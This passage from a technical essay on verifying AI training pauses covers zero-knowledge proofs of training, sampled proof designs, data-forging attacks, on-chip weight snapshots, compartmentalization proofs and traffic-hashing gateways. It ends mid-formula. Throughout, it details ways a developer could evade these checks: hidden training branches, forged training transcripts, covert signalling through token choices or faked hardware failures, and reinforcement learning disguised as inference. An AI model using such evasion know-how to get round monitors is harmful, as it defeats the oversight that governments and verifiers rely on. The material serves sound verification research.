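With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer could convince anyone that it had followed the declared procedure without revealing its weights or data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The prover rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. A matrix multiplication becomes many small multiplications and additions. For functions that are hard to express this way, the prover shows that each input and output appear together in a table of permitted pairs. The prover commits to the intermediate values and then proves that all the equations hold.

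Much of the work uses a method called sumcheck. To prove a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms, the prover answers n random challenges from the verifier, each of which halves the size of the problem. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 challenges, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing them all.

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step adds a backward pass and a weight update, and a run has many steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training. A later system, Kaizen, improved the way proofs of many steps combine. VeriLoRA then proved a training step for an adapter attached to a model with up to 13 billion weights, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also covers adapters. Their reported proving times are not directly comparable, because the hardware and the tasks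 differ:

| System | What one proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | One training pass for a logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 72 seconds |
| Kaizen | One step for VGG-11, an image classifier | 15 to 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One adapter step for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One adapter step, model size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |

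The range for Kaizen comes from two sources. Srivastava and her co-authors give 22 minutes, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives about 15.

VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps themselves. Memory is another limit. Xia and colleagues report that proving one training step for a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and that the computation fits on an 80 GB chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

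Even so, proving a small adapter fine-tune is feasible. At 249 seconds per step, proving 500 steps for a model with 13 billion weights would take about 35 hours on one GPU, provided the batches were no larger than in VeriLoRA's tests. Proving a full frontier training run is far less feasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and his co-authors cite an earlier estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

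Like FlashProve, these systems prove a whole-number version of the calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and his co-authors accept this for inference but not for training. Small differences from the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic carry over from one training step to the next, so the proved weights differ slightly from those the GPUs produced. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* guarantees correct training only up to such approximations, so verification must again allow a tolerance.

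Liang and colleagues prove a checkpoint's performance rather than its training. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the checkpoint predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained. However, the proof contains no information about how the developer trained the model, so a checkpoint with a month of secret training could pass as easily as any other.

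### A design for frontier training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a way to avoid most of this computation. The developer trains on GPUs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and later proves only a random sample of the individual calculations, including their rounding. The design, which nobody has built in full, is for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text.

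Before training, the developer publishes

h = H(H(S) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀))

where R gives the root of a Merkle tree. D is the dataset, W₀ the starting weights and S a precise description of one training step, including the order of the additions. S itself stays secret. After a pause, W₀ would be the snapshot.

The developer then produces a "genesis proof". The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step from W₀ and proves that it followed S. The developer can't prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which examples the verifier will pick. The resulting weights become the first link in a public chain of hashes, and at every later step the developer adds commitments to six sets of intermediate values per layer.

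All these commitments come from the developer, which could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The design therefore includes network witnesses, devices that hash the data passing between machines. In the stronger version, the verifier owns the devices. In the weaker one, network cards in the developer's cluster sign the hashes, and the verifier has to trust their firmware. Machines in a large run exchange data at every step, so a verifier could detect extra steps by counting the exchanges. The devices don't record traffic between chips inside a single machine.

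The verifier also commits to a secret random seed before training. Once the chain is complete, the verifier signs its end and then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and numbers to check. The developer reloads its stored weights, repeats the selected calculations and proves that the results match its commitments. If 1 percent of the numbers in one committed set are wrong, 4,605 random checks have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all.

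The step proofs can also enforce limits. A developer might commit in advance to a maximum amount of compute, F_max. Each proof would then update the running total, F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), where f(t) is the compute used in step t, and show that F(t) ≤ F_max. The developer might also commit to using no reinforcement learning in the run, which would suit the partial pauses of 2026.

A developer that trains on extra data would have to use examples missing from the committed dataset. If it uses α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks find an undeclared example with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Two checks have a 99 percent chance of catching a developer that used ten times the declared amount. If it used only 5 percent more than declared, the same chance requires 95 checks.

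### Two to ten percent, and 36 months

The paper estimates the costs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, assuming a training budget of $100 million:

| Part | Estimated share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measurements on Llama 7B |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an improved program; the tested one took 1.6–3.3% |
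| Storing the last 100 steps of weights | Under 0.1% | Calculation |
| Producing the proofs | About 0.33% | Calculation for a chosen mix of checks |
| Total | About 2–10% | |

The cost of the proofs depends heavily on how many steps the verifier checks. Proving all layers of one step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, and the mix in the table includes only ten such proofs. The paper's main security figure is based on a sample of 1,000 steps. If 1 percent of all steps were false, a sample of that size would have about a 0.004 percent chance of missing them all. But 1,000 full proofs would cost about $14 million, more than the whole 2 to 10 percent. If only one step in a run of 100,000 were false, they would have just a 1 percent chance of catching it. The paper therefore calls its sampling "detection-grade".

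After a pause, the declared training may be short enough for a developer to prove every step. At $14,000 each, 500 full step proofs would cost about $7 million. Replaying the similar-sized safety fine-tune described earlier would take perhaps 130 GPU-hours, or about $260 at the paper's price of $2 per hour. A developer would therefore choose the proofs only if the two sides couldn't agree on a machine to do the replay.

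Peigné-Lefebvre and his co-authors expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and special verification chips to take six to ten years. Their estimate depends on solving 13 open problems. The one they consider riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, which nobody has done yet. If that is infeasible, the design will have to change.

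The design also leaves out several common kinds of training:

- Mixture-of-experts models choose which parts of the network to use for each token, so the developer can't list every calculation in advance.
- In reinforcement learning, the proof would also have to cover the model's attempts and their scores. The paper suggests starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a fixed rule can score.
- In training across several sites, different organisations may control the network links, and their witnesses' records would have to agree.

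The current design would therefore not cover most of the training that developers resumed after the pauses of 2026.

### What a perfect proof would add

Suppose engineers solve all these problems, and a developer can prove every step of any training run without revealing its data or weights. The developer logs a snapshot, pauses, and later presents a new model with a proof that the declared training turned the snapshot into the new weights. This would establish claim (3) for that line of weights without a tolerance, sampling or a trusted inspector. If proofs of inference used the same commitment to the new weights, customers could trace an answer to those weights and, through the declared training, to the snapshot.

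A proof that 500 steps lead from one set of weights to another doesn't show when those steps took place. A developer could do its declared training during the pause and present it afterwards. The genesis proof could prevent this, although its inventors don't discuss pauses. If the verifier waited until the pause ended to choose the examples for the first step, the proof would show that the training started after the pause, just as a public random number can show that training started after the number was published.

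Even then, the developer could use training data written by a secret model or train an undeclared branch, so claim (4) would remain open.

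## Why proof of training done is not proof of training withheld

Better proofs would not settle claim (4), because a training record describes the history of particular weights, while a pause is a promise about everything the developer computes. The argument has three premises:

- A valid proof of training shows that some history of computation leads to a given set of weights.
- A claim to have paused covers all computation in a period, including any whose results outsiders never see.
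- A developer that kept its promise and one that trained an undeclared branch can hand over identical records.

It follows that no test of the record alone can tell the two developers apart. Suppose a test V accepts the honest developer's record, R_h, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the cheating developer's record, R_c, is the same, then

Pr[V accepts R_c] = Pr[V accepts R_h] ≥ 1 − δ

This holds even if parts of the test are random, such as which intervals are re-run. Follow-up questions about the declared training don't help either. The cheating developer did that training, so it has every file an honest developer would have.

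The record may cover very little of what a developer could have computed. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 3.36 million GPU-hours in two weeks. The declared safety fine-tune described earlier would take perhaps 130 of them, about 0.004 percent. Even if a verifier reproduced every step of that fine-tune exactly, they would not learn how the remaining GPU-hours were used.

### Four ways to train behind a valid record

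In the simplest case, the developer further trains a private copy of the model on other machines. The snapshot's hash does not change and the training histories of its declared descendants remain valid, so all three premises hold.

A developer could also train a new model from random weights, and rules that trace the snapshot's descendants would not apply to it. The developer might have a valid proof-of-learning for the new model but would never submit it.

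A developer could also train a student model on the snapshot's answers. A paused developer is normally allowed to keep running its snapshot, so generating millions of answers would look like ordinary service. If the developer promised only to stop training "this model", training the student might not break the promise. The pause therefore has to cover training any model, anywhere. An article on AI and arms control in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, treats a hidden cluster as a detection problem, and a training run spread across several firms or countries as an accounting and attribution problem.

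In the last case, the developer trains a branch during the pause and later presents it as the product of declared training after the pause. This record contains a false statement, the date of the training, so a verifier has something to find. There are three places to look:

- Log dates probably won't expose it, because a file may be older than its log entry. The developer can log its old checkpoints one by one after the pause, at the pace of a normal run, and every timestamp will be genuine.
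- Computing time catches only an impatient developer. If the declared training needs 2 million GPU-hours and the developer has 10,000 chips, it takes at least 200 hours, or just over eight days. A model that appears five days after the pause is suspicious, but one that appears after nine days is not.
- Data commitments are the best defence, because a data order set by a public random number issued after the pause would force the developer to train again.

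Even then, the developer would benefit from the secret work, because it could have tried fifty training recipes during the pause and used the best one for its declared run. Aguirre and Millet note that developers already have many incentives to under-report how much training and how many unplanned changes go into a model, so missing trial runs would not by themselves show whether a developer had cheated or just kept poor records.

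The developer might instead try to invent a data history that fits the checkpoints it already has. Machine unlearning researchers have studied this kind of forgery in detail.

### Proving that a model did not use some data

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after someone invokes the European Union's right to be forgotten. A developer that has to show its model no longer depends on a certain photograph could retrain the model without the photograph and submit the training transcript as proof.

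In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues describe a way to cheat. The developer leaves the model unchanged and keeps all the checkpoints from the original run, but replaces each batch in the transcript that contained the photograph with a batch that produces nearly the same update. The forged transcript passes if a re-run of each step lands within the verifier's tolerance, ε, of the next checkpoint.

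Suitable replacements exist because each update averages over a batch. If updates from single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. The probability that this average lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this bound is 1 percent. The averages of two independent batches from the same source therefore both lie within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98 percent of the time.

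Thudi and colleagues proved that for any error tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that can be forged using entirely different data. The forger needs unlimited data and a free choice of batch size. In tests on LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, they forged training steps with errors of about 10⁻⁶ using batches of 1,000 images. They concluded that no sequence of checkpoints is enough to prove unlearning, and that an outsider has to audit the process.

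Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, replied that a verifier need not accept near matches, because training is deterministic on the same hardware and software. An exact forgery has to satisfy

z₁g₁ + z₂g₂ + … + zₘgₘ = 0

where gᵢ is the gradient on example i, and zᵢ is 1 if the forger removes that example from the batch, −1 if it adds it and 0 otherwise. At least one z must differ from 0. Checking every combination would take far too long, so Baluta examines only the last binary digit of each number. Adding or subtracting a number affects the last digit of the total in the same way. If no group of gradients has last digits that cancel out, no exact forgery is possible. For example, with g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (2, 1), every permitted combination contains an odd number, so none can equal zero.

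All 55 checkpoints that Baluta tested, from three types of image classifier, passed this check and were therefore unforgeable, including some from setups that earlier researchers had considered forgeable. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), the conference paper on the same work, attributes the conflict to differences in how researchers define forgery. The proof covers only one step at a time, in fixed-point arithmetic, with replacements from the same training set. Baluta also notes that a different run could still end in the same final weights.

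Requiring an exact match is often impractical when the verifier has different chips from the trainer. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the errors in forgeries with those that hardware causes in honest re-runs. In ordinary 32-bit training, honest re-runs of a step differed from the recorded result by no more than about 10⁻⁶. Known attacks that replaced a whole batch of training data differed by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error.

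The gap between the attack's error and honest error was much smaller in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. When an attack replaced just one example in a batch of 100, its error was sometimes about the same size as honest error. A safe tolerance is also hard to choose. For one LeNet model, honest error was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of GPU and 10⁻⁷ on a different type, or 10⁻⁶ with deterministic settings. A verifier that set its tolerance from its own GPU could reject an honest developer that had used a different type.

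Suliman and colleagues also proved that exact forgeries exist for some simple networks if the forged examples can contain any real numbers. But the resulting images may have impossible pixel values, and the researchers conjecture that finding valid ones may be computationally infeasible. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known forging methods within a zero-knowledge system, and notes that a forged batch need not be the same size as the original.

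For a pause, these replies mainly strengthen claim (3). With a tight tolerance, a developer would struggle to fit old checkpoints to a new data history. If a public random number determines every batch, the developer can't even choose the replacement batches.

They don't help with claim (4), because unlearning concerns a model that the verifier can examine. The photograph could have influenced that model only through its training, so a complete and unforgeable training history without the photograph proves that the model never learned from it. The developer could still have trained a second model on the photograph and kept it private, and a verifier checking a pause needs to rule out that kind of hidden training.

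### Would a hidden model be worth having?

The best reply to this argument is that a secret model is worthless until somebody uses it, so the parties could forbid anyone to run a model whose weights and training history are not in the log. A developer could still secretly train a branch, but to gain anything from it, the developer would have to use it or forge a history for it, and either would risk detection.

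The reply works well for public products, because customers can demand proof that the answers came from logged weights. The checks on training histories make it difficult for a company to get a branch past that demand and sell it to millions of people. If a developer wanted the branch only to release a better product, the rule could remove most of the incentive to cheat.

Internal use is much harder to detect. A developer could have the branch write code, design experiments or suggest a better training method. The results might be a few pages of text, which a researcher could retype and present as their own work.

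Running the model would also take far fewer chips than training it. The test of GLM-5.1 described earlier needed only eight GPUs, which is 0.08 percent of a 10,000-chip cluster. A verifier enforcing the rule inside the company would have to account for computing on that scale. The reply therefore still depends on an almost complete account of the developer's machines, and a more detailed one than a verifier would need to find a large training run.

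A branch can also be valuable before anyone uses it, because its owner would start weeks ahead of rivals if the pause collapsed. A rule on using the branch would then come too late, since the training would already be complete. According to War on the Rocks, one question that any monitoring agreement has to answer is whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

### What arms control can prove

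In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

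Neither three nor seven inspections would have proved that no test had taken place, but seismometers could detect undeclared shocks, and inspectors could investigate some of the doubtful ones. A training record is more like a list of the tests a government admits to. Checking each entry more closely would not reveal a test missing from the list.

Verifying that something did not happen can be easy if it would be impossible to hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* gives the example of early twentieth-century naval agreements, which needed no cooperative inspections because states did not think anyone could conceal a naval build-up. Cyberweapons are the opposite, because a state can develop and stockpile them in secret. Large training runs fall between the two, because they need many chips and a lot of power, but permitted work needs the same equipment.

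The report calls an agreement "verifiable in theory" if compliance or a breach would produce evidence that could become known to the verifier. A training pause meets this standard, because training is a physical process that uses machines and electricity. The argument about identical records therefore means that the verifier needs evidence the developer did not select, not that a pause is unverifiable.

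### The missing premise

Let U be all the computation a developer carries out during the pause, R the part that appears in the record, and F all forbidden training. A perfect check of the record establishes that R contains no forbidden training:

R ∩ F = ∅

Claim (4) says the same about everything the developer computed:

U ∩ F = ∅

The second statement follows from the first only if the record includes every computation in U that could have been training. If this premise of complete coverage holds, a clean record proves that the developer kept its promise. Otherwise, the developer could have done any amount of training outside the record.

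Partial coverage can still limit how much training a developer could have hidden. If a verifier accounts for 99 percent of the 3.36 million GPU-hours in the earlier example, 33,600 remain unexplained. That is very little for training a frontier model from scratch, but enough for more than 250 fine-tunes like the declared one. The coverage needed therefore depends on the smallest amount of training the parties want to rule out.

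The evidence also has to cover machines the developer rents, borrows or does not disclose. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that developers can train one model in several data centres, so verifiers must be able to tell whether work done in different places and at different times belongs to the same model. A verifier needs an account of what the declared machines computed, and separate evidence that the developer had no others.

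## Accounting for every computation on declared hardware

A chip normally keeps no trace of a job once it starts a new one, so someone has to collect evidence of what a developer's machines compute while the machines are running. Researchers have proposed collecting it from the chips' memory or from the cables that connect the machines to the outside world.

### Random copies of the weights in memory

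Shavit's monitoring scheme uses the chips' memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards. Each chip holds one shard and updates it after every training step, so the shard at any moment reflects all the training so far. The scheme has four steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of its memory that holds the weights.
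2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the copy.
3. The developer later has to explain each hash with a training transcript that leads to those weights.
4. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

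The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each copy.

During a pause, a chip that serves the frozen model should hold only shards of the snapshot. If the verifier asks about a shard's hash, the developer can produce the shard in a sealed environment, where a program checks whether it is in the committed file. A shard from an undeclared branch would not be in the file, so the developer would have to admit the training or forge a transcript for it.

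The number of inspections depends on how many chips took part. Suppose k of the developer's C chips train secretly for T days, and each chip saves f copies a day on average. In simplified form, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating copy is

q = (k/C)·(1 − e^(−fT))

and s inspections find at least one such chip with probability 1 − (1 − q)ˢ. Shavit uses f = 0.1, or one copy every ten days. If 1,000 of 10,000 chips trained secretly for two weeks, q would be about 7.5 percent, and 30 inspections would have a 90 percent chance of finding one. If only 100 chips took part, it would take 305.

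Shavit also estimated the work needed to catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a world with 10 million chips. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Short runs are much harder to catch. The safety fine-tune described earlier takes about 130 GPU-hours, or 5.4 chip-days. At 0.1 copies per chip per day, the expected total is 0.54 copies, so there is only a 42 percent chance that any copy of the run exists. Inspecting every chip would not raise that chance. To reach 95 percent, each chip would have to save a copy about every 43 hours. Saving copies that often would slow honest work, because the other chips in a large run may have to wait while one is frozen.

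The firmware is another weak point, because a developer with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Shavit accepts this and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. The firmware also has to identify which part of the memory holds weights. AI chips do other work too, such as climate modelling, and there is no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

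### Work that needs only a small input

A newer method examines only what goes into and out of a group of chips. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) describe a property that they argue inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks.

Let P be a fixed program that includes the frozen weights and the code for running them. A workload is compartmentalized if the developer can divide all the traffic into pairs, each with an input x and an output y, such that

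y = P(x), |x| < A, |y| < B and c(x) ≤ K

Here |x| and |y| are the sizes of the input and output, c(x) is the computation needed to produce y from x, and A, B and K are agreed limits.

Inference from a snapshot fits this description. Anyone with the frozen weights and code can reproduce a reply from the prompt and random seed with a modest amount of computation. One of the paper's co-authors estimates the input at about 2 MB for a million tokens.

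The same co-author considers a training run on one trillion tokens, which is small by current standards. If the developer presents the final checkpoint as one output, the input is all the training data, about 2 TB. Both the input and the computation are then about a million times larger than for an ordinary reply.

The developer could instead present each training step as a separate pair, with no more data than a long prompt. But each step starts from the training state left by the previous one, and that state counts as input because it isn't part of the frozen program. For Kimi K3, an openly released language model, the training state would be roughly 10 to 20 TB, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the 2 MB prompt. Compression would reduce this, but it would have to shrink the state by a factor of millions to match the prompt.

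To check the property, the developer first commits to the weights and the code. Devices hash all traffic entering and leaving the group of machines. The developer divides this record into input-output pairs, and the verifier picks some at random. For each one, the developer loads the committed program and the input onto a separate replay machine. The output must match the recorded output within the agreed limits. The replay machine can belong to the developer, because the verifier compares only hashes of the machine's inputs and outputs. The verifier never sees the weights, the code or the customers' prompts.

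Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their protocols while carrying out a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to cheat. Smaller training jobs would be harder to rule out. At 2 bytes per weight, an adapter with 200 million weights takes up 400 MB, only 200 times the size of the long prompt, and an adapter with a million weights would be no larger than the prompt. Tighter limits could exclude small adapters but would also exclude long prompts. The method therefore suits a pause on large training runs better than a ban on all fine-tuning.

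Training would fail the check even when done honestly, so a developer allowed to do some training would have to do it on separate machines and provide a transcript as evidence.

### Hashing the traffic without a trusted chip

All this requires a record of the traffic that the developer can't edit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that would produce such a record for every link between a data centre and the outside world.

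Each side suspects the other's electronics. Cankaya notes in his draft that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have failed with anything more complex than very simple chips. The gateway instead uses optical splitters, which in their simplest form are glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into both. An inspector can check a splitter under a microscope.

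The verifier's processor hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes. A splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the processor sends, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that no secrets went with them.

The verifier worries, conversely, that the developer will smuggle results out. The developer could encode them in fields of internet packets that the sender can fill freely, such as port numbers, or in the gaps between packets. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. For each one, the verifier and developer commit to separate numbers, reveal them, and combine them, so that neither controls the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

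The developer has to store the data behind the hashes. In Cankaya's draft, the verifier later selects some of the hashes at random, and the developer loads the data behind them into the sealed audit room, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation. Each side's computer checks the hashes, re-runs the computation and determines whether it was training or inference and which model it involved. Only a result that both computers reach leaves the room.

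Cankaya thinks aggregate figures, such as a model's overall training compute or the share of computing spent on inference, are too coarse to expose covert training. He wants evidence that identifies every forward pass.

Even a perfect gateway controls only what leaves the building, so a developer could train an undeclared branch inside, keep it on the disks and collect it when the monitoring ends. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device does not directly prevent this, and suggest adding taps to the internal network. Regular memory wipes would also help, if engineers can make them fast enough.

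### How much a clean sample rules out

The verifier can't replay everything, so it needs to know what a clean sample says about the rest. As with random checks on stored checkpoints, if a share q of the records is false, n random checks all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n clean checks, the verifier can therefore be 95 percent confident that less than about 3/n of the records are false. "Confident" has a specific meaning here: if the true share were larger, a clean result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

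For the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for two weeks, a total of 3.36 million GPU-hours, the rule gives:

| Clean checks | Largest false share | GPU-hours that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 33,600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,360 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 1,000 |
| 77,500 | 0.004% | 130 |

The last row shows what it takes to rule out a single secret fine-tune of 130 GPU-hours. The percentages don't depend on the size of the data centre, but the GPU-hours do. With ten times as many chips, the verifier would need ten times as many checks to rule out the same amount of training.

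The last column also holds only if every record represents the same amount of computing. If a single record could hide a week of training, 300 clean checks would be little evidence against further training. The limit K on the computation in each pair deals with this, if the verifier can enforce it.

The records also have to account for the machines' full capacity. When a chip generates text, it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and typically uses less than half its arithmetic capacity. A developer might use some of the rest for hidden training. If that training sends nothing across a monitored link, replaying the recorded traffic won't reveal it.

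If those gaps are closed and the sample is clean, a verifier can be 95 percent confident that less than 3/n of the work on the monitored machines differed from what the developer declared, which is a limited form of claim (4).

### The price of exact replay

Replay doesn't need much hardware. Suppose the replay machines have 1 percent of the data centre's computing power, and each replay takes ten times as much computing as the original because the hardware is different. They could then check 0.1 percent of the work. A developer that included 1,000 false computations would have a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, falling to 5 percent with 3,000.

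Rounding is the bigger problem, because a verifier that accepts small differences lets the developer choose between nearly equal tokens, and those choices can carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every GPU is busy and the developer controls all the outputs.

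They reply that inference can be replayed exactly. If the developer logs how it grouped the requests, which software versions it used, how it divided the work and which random seeds it chose, identical hardware can reproduce the output bit for bit. They also cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has released software for deterministic inference and reports little loss of speed. The target in Cankaya's draft is for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

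### Training that looks like inference

A simpler proposal is to limit the bandwidth between servers. Ordinary training sends huge updates between machines, while inference mostly sends text. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference. At 10 MB a second per rack, sending one full update for a trillion-weight model, at 1 byte per weight, would take about 28 hours.

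Some training methods need far less communication. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained on machines that exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. For a trillion-weight model at the same settings, each exchange would be about 27 GB and take about 46 minutes at 10 MB a second. If a step takes ten seconds, the machines would compute for five minutes between exchanges, so training would run roughly ten times slower than normal. This would slow a cheater but not stop it, though it may not apply to frontier training, since Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of machines and a frontier data centre would need thousands. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers includes one on how far distributed training threatens controls on computing, and on possible countermeasures.

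Replay is a better defence than a speed limit here. Even compressed to 27 GB, an update is more than 10,000 times larger than the 2 MB prompt, and the machines could not reproduce it from the frozen program and a small input.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because most of the computation can be genuine inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an assessment based on about a week of research, concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective for this reason. A developer could have the model attempt tasks on monitored machines, using 95 percent of its computing power, and then train on the attempts with the other 5 percent, hidden elsewhere. Every record from the monitored machines would still replay correctly.

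The checks do restrict this plan, because the monitored machines may run only the logged snapshot. They can't generate attempts from the improved weights, and training on an outdated model's attempts usually becomes less useful as the improved model diverges from it. The developer could try to send in small updates disguised as prompts or video. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on hidden data entering the data centre and leave that problem to later research.

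Inspecting the content might expose the plan, since thousands of attempts at the same scored task look suspicious. The audit room lets the verifier inspect the content, while compartmentalization hides it. Even in the audit room, the developer could say that it was testing the model, which is normal during a pause and produces similar records. This objection is especially strong for the pauses of 2026, because most of them concerned reinforcement learning.

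### Faults that look like cheating

In Cankaya's draft, a wrong answer from a replay doesn't show whether the developer declared false settings, the equipment failed, or the work wasn't what the developer claimed. If the two sides' computers produce different results, the room releases no verdict and the mismatch triggers an investigation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

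Like training records, replay therefore needs an agreed allowance for accidental faults, and the sampling rule can allow for a few. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n with no failures among n checks to 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two.

If the two sides agree to overlook one failure in 10,000, the developer can falsify about that share of its work without attracting attention. In the 10,000-chip example, that is 336 GPU-hours, enough for more than two of the small fine-tunes.

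Developers could also fake hardware failures to send signals. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. By choosing where each reply breaks off, a developer could send up to 13 bits per failure, or about 1 kilobit a day, which is far too little to transmit a model.

### What engineers have built

Most of this system exists only on paper, and the parts are at different stages:

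| Part | Stage |
|---|---|
| Random copies of weights on the chip | High-level design from 2023; NVIDIA has used similar firmware controls to limit cryptocurrency mining |
| Proofs of compartmentalization | Protocols and an argument for their security |
| Gateway that hashes traffic | Detailed design; a software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second |
| Sealed audit room | Working draft |
| Deterministic inference | Released software |
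| Bandwidth limits | Experiments and a prototype by Amodo Design |

The gateway would have to handle links of 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times faster than the simulation. Cankaya and colleagues note that other researchers have already built devices that rewrite packets at that speed, though those devices were designed for a single party to control. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. Specialists in cybersecurity and physical security would then need to test it, because the design fails if the data centre has any other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio transmitter.

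### Machines nobody declared

The design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared machines, because a gateway can record only the data centre where it is installed. The verifier needs a separate way to find those machines.

Shavit proposes that governments record the serial number and owner of each new advanced AI chip as it leaves the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies can make them. Inspectors would then ask to see randomly chosen chips to confirm that the owner had not secretly resold them. Several companies might also each lend a few chips to a secret joint training run, which would be hard to spot by inspecting any one company's chips. To catch this, Shavit proposes sampling from all the companies' chips as if they had a single owner.

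Tracking new chips does not account for those already sold. When Shavit wrote in 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many lacked the security features his scheme needs, and governments might be unable to locate them. He expected the older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster.

The AI Futures Project estimates that governments might keep the unmonitored share of the world's AI computing as low as 0.1 percent, the optimistic end of its range. In a world with 10 million equally powerful chips, that would be 10,000 chips, the same number as in the example cluster above. A single company would probably struggle to gather that many in secret, though a government might manage it. In two weeks, 1,000 of them could do 336,000 GPU-hours of training, enough for more than 2,500 of the small fine-tunes, and none of that work would pass through a monitored cable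 or chip.

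## How much training separates two sets of weights

Suppose an auditor can compare the snapshot, perhaps through a custodian, with the weights that a developer uses after a pause. The developer says that 500 training steps separate the two, and the auditor wants to rule out 5,000. To do that, the auditor needs an upper bound on the amount of training. Most comparisons of two weight files give a lower bound, and some show only that one model descends from the other. These comparisons also cover only the weights that the developer hands over.

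### How far the weights moved

The auditor can start by subtracting one file from the other. What the difference implies depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language-model developers use Adam or a close variant, which in simplified form changes each weight by

Δw = η·m/√v

where η is the step size (also called the learning rate), m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. A large gradient raises both m and √v, so their ratio usually stays near or below 1, and the weight moves by at most about η per step.

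The exact limit on the ratio, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) show in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, is

|m|/√v ≤ (1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

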